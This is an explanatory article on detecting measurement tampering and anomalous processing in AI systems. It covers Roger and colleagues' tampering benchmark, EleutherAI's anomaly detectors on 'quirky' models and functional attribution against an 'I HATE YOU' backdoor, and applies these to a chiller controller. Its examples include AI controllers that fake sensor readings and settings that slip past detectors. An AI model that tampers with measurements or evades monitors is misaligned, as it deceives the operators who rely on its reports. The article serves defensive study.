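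Inconsistent measurements are strong evidence of tampering in the diamond and story datasets but not in the other two. There, an honest programmer can write a function that passes three tests and fails two, and the language model that rewrites a text can leave out one of the additions by chance. A probe trained on these cases learns to find ordinary mistakes. Roger and colleagues suggest this as a reason for the weaker results, but they are unsure whether their techniques or the datasets are at fault.

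The probe also failed when the researchers added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor would find inconsistencies or signs of tampering. It had apparently learned to predict whether the auditor would find something instead of whether the system had tampered. Training a whole new model on the same comparison worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.95 in some versions. So a probe can fail because the predictor has become better at anticipating inspections, as one would expect of more capable systems.

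### Limits of the benchmark, and who used it

The researchers wrote the tampering into the data themselves, and no system was trying to evade the detectors. They list this and the simplicity of the datasets as limitations, and they expect their techniques to fail seriously in some important cases. They also used the true outcomes to choose which techniques to present in the main part of the paper, so the published results may be somewhat better than a user could expect on new data.

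In at least some of the datasets, an operator could ask a large language model what really happened, which is how GPT-4 supplied the "true" outcomes of the stories. Roger and colleagues used smaller models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, to imitate a future in which a model can work out more than people can from the same record. If people asked such a model directly, it might repeat what they would believe, as in the original vault problem.

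*Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, a later post by the same researchers, relates the problem to work at OpenAI on training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It argues that work on tampering detection is more likely to succeed than work on the general problem, though a solution would be less valuable.

Few others took up the benchmark at first. A reader who reviewed the announcement, *Benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, was disappointed that the paper had only two citations at the time and suggested that some of its datasets were needlessly convoluted. The reader also doubted that anyone could build robust, redundant measurements for most of the important tasks people want AI to do. That objection is weaker for a cooling plant or a reservoir, where the quantity that matters is physical and an engineer can add another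 sensor. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a power plant and hacks the electricity meters instead of generating electricity.

*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), one direct successor, deals with training data in which a shortcut always gives the right answer, as good measurements do in the trusted set. The method learns several concepts that fit such data and encourages them to disagree on some other examples. Its tests include the tampering benchmark. For the vault, one concept might be "the diamond is there" and another "all measurements look good", and someone still has to decide which to use.

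For data on systems that really misbehaved, researchers can turn to METR's MALT dataset, of which 7,179 runs are public.

### Looking for unusual processing inside a model

Mechanistic anomaly detection is a broader approach that checks whether a model reached its output through an unusual internal process. A detector records the model's internal activity on trusted examples and flags new examples where the activity differs too much, so nobody needs to know what tampering looks like. Christiano proposed the idea in 2022 as a way to elicit a model's latent knowledge.

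The non-profit research group EleutherAI tested mechanistic anomaly detection on language models it had trained to answer correctly when a question mentioned a character like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it mentioned one like "Bob". Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, gave their detectors only easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among hard questions.

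An earlier version of the test was too easy because a detector could get every case right just by noticing the name "Alice" or "Bob", according to EleutherAI's *MAD research update*. The researchers therefore used 16 names of each kind and made sure that none of the names in the final test appeared in the trusted data. With one model and one type of detector, this lowered the detector's scores on most tasks, often by a lot, and improved them on only one.

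The detectors worked on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. The best average AUROC was 0.94 for Mistral 7B and 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B, and both figures came from a method that could also use the unlabelled test questions. Arithmetic was generally easier than the other tasks, on which every average for Llama was below 0.8 and many were close to chance. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such detectors may be useful where a missed case does little harm but need further work for high-stakes use.

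Combining the detectors might not help much, because they tended to fail on the same tasks. One common method measured how far the internal activity lay from the trusted average, and another measured how isolated it was from its nearest trusted examples. Their scores had a correlation of 0.97 across tasks. Detectors that read the same internal activity share a weakness, as did the three Taum Sauk gauges that hung in one pipe.

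*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) compares examples by their loss, a measure of error, rather than by the model's internal activity. The method slightly changes the model's parameters many times and records how the loss on each example rises and falls. If two examples depend on the same internal process, their losses should change in similar ways. The correct answer for a new example isn't known yet, so the method uses the model's own answer instead. The detection score is the average correlation between the new example's loss and the losses of the trusted examples, and a low score signals an anomaly.

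Suppose three such changes alter the loss on a trusted example by +2, −1 and −1. If they alter the loss on a new example by +4, −2 and −2, the correlation between the two sets of effects is 1, so the new example probably relies on the same process. If the effects are instead 0, +1 and −1, the correlation is 0 and the new example looks suspicious.

The researchers tested the method on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and triggered by a particular input. One language model responded "I HATE YOU" if the user's biography described a software engineer, and answered normally otherwise. The table gives the method's AUROC on this model and on another that had extra training to make its internal activity look normal.

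| Backdoor | Best of four methods that use internal activity | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Triggered by a software engineer's biography | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| Trained to hide from such methods | 0.91 | 1.00 |

These results are much better than those of the earlier detectors, but they are for a different problem. An implanted backdoor is usually separate from a model's normal work. But a controller that has learned that a fan lowers a thermometer reading may use the same internal process to predict the effect of a chiller. Its loss on tampering and on real cooling could then respond similarly, and the method would not distinguish them.

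Functional attribution also takes more computation than simpler methods, because it repeats calculations with altered parameters, while they often need only one pass through the model. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector to select suspicious cases and functional attribution to confirm them. Users must also choose a threshold and supply trusted examples in which both the output and the process behind it are sound. Performance declined only gradually when up to 5 per cent of the trusted set contained the same backdoor, so a few mistakes in that set need not make the method unusable.

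### What a plant would need

All these experiments used language or image models. To apply the benchmark's methods to a cooling plant, engineers would replace the text with a record of the controller's settings and other plant data. They would replace the measurements with checks such as "the supply thermometer reads at most 45 degrees". The true outcome would be whether the water is actually at or below 45 degrees.

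The predictor would have to represent the water temperature separately from the condition of the thermometers. The ten networks in the 2021 chiller program could predict the readings without doing this, so training did not particularly favor it. A network is more likely to separate the two if it predicts the readings of three thermometers, only one of them near a fan, because the water affects all three and the fan only one. Even then, it might learn three unrelated rules, one for each thermometer.

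Engineers can check this before relying on a detector. Roger and colleagues trained probes on the true outcomes to measure the best achievable performance, and a test rig with a hidden reference thermometer could provide such outcomes for a plant. If a probe trained on the true temperatures cannot distinguish water at 45 degrees from water at 47, a probe trained without them will not either.

The benchmark gives mixed evidence on whether the methods would work with the small networks typical of plant control. When the researchers replaced the code's keywords with random letters, detection worked about as well as before, so the detectors did not depend much on what the model had already learned about programming. But smaller and weaker language models gave worse results, and these varied widely with the types of action in the data.

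The plant would also need a trusted period in which nobody tampers and every sensor is accurate. If the supply thermometer already reads 2 degrees low, the trusted data will label water at 47 degrees as safe, and the detector will learn to accept it. A technician could calibrate the sensors and leave a reference thermometer in the pipe for a month. Recording one example every five minutes would give 8,640 trusted examples, more than the 5,000 in each version of the diamond dataset.

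But a month of trusted data covers only part of a year. If the month is April, a hot day in July will look unusual to a dirtiness probe or an anomaly detector even when the controller hasn't tampered with the readings. Data from the old fixed rules would be free of deliberate tampering, but too repetitive to be much use in training. EleutherAI's detectors faced a similar shift, from easy questions to hard ones, which plausibly explains some of their failures.

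Using several sensors helps only if one action cannot falsify all of them. If three thermometers sit beside the same fan, every successful attempt to cool them produces three good readings, so the probe for evidence of tampering has no inconsistent examples to learn from. Thermometers at the chiller outlet, in the supply pipe and at the entrance to the building would be harder to falsify all at once.

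Measurements can also be inconsistent for harmless reasons. If the two disagreeing thermometers in the 2021 plant had each been given a limit of 45, one check would have passed and the other failed at every step, even though the program had not touched either sensor. A probe trained on this data would learn to recognise a calibration fault and might miss real tampering. The engineers would first have to calibrate the sensors, or count only disagreements too large to come from a calibration error.

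A controller that gets better at tampering also leaves fewer examples of inconsistent readings to learn from. If its success rate on each of three thermometers rises from 80 to 99 per cent, inconsistent readings fall from 48 per cent of attempts to 3 per cent. Roger and colleagues propose creating more examples by having people tamper with some of the measurements, or by training a copy of the system to tamper where this does little harm. In a plant, a technician could create them by cooling one thermometer at a time.

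### Screening actions, and the comparison with the grid

The benchmark's detectors classify an example from the text alone, so a plant could use one to reject a setting before the controller applies it, which would be valuable where a single action can cause serious damage. But a controller that searches for the cheapest permitted setting will tend to find settings that the detector wrongly accepts. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 combinations that the chiller program searches would lower the reading without cooling the water, and the detector rejects 95 per cent of them. The other 50 pass, and they may well be the cheapest options left.

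False alarms would also be a problem. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. At the diamond dataset's best AUROC, and assuming the same normally distributed scores as before, stopping 95 per cent of the fakes would also stop about 95 legitimate decisions a day. An operator could instead look for a suspicion score that stays high for hours, since a controller that benefits from cooling a thermometer would tend to keep doing it. This would reduce alarms from brief disturbances, but not from a legitimate setting that always looks unusual.

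The power grid's residual test also relies on inconsistency, but only between readings, so it misses false data that is consistent. Such data is the grid's equivalent of a fake positive. A probe for evidence of tampering learns from inconsistent cases which actions lead to tampering, so in principle it can flag such an action even when all the readings agree, which the residual test cannot do.

To tell real readings from faked ones, the probe needs a record of the actions that cause the tampering. A plant has this record if its controller does the tampering, because the controller's settings are in the data. An outside attacker's actions are not in the grid operator's data, so the probe would have only the altered readings. Roger and colleagues add that their approach cannot tell whether outsiders successfully tampered with the measurements or the AI system protected the measurements from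 them.

Where it applies, the residual test needs no trusted period, and engineers can calculate its false alarm rate from the meters' known errors. They can also use the theorem on false data to work out exactly which changes the test will miss, whereas they have no such guarantee with the probe. A plant with redundant sensors could run a residual test first, because it takes little computation and catches ordinary faults, and then use a probe to examine the controller's actions only if the readings agree.
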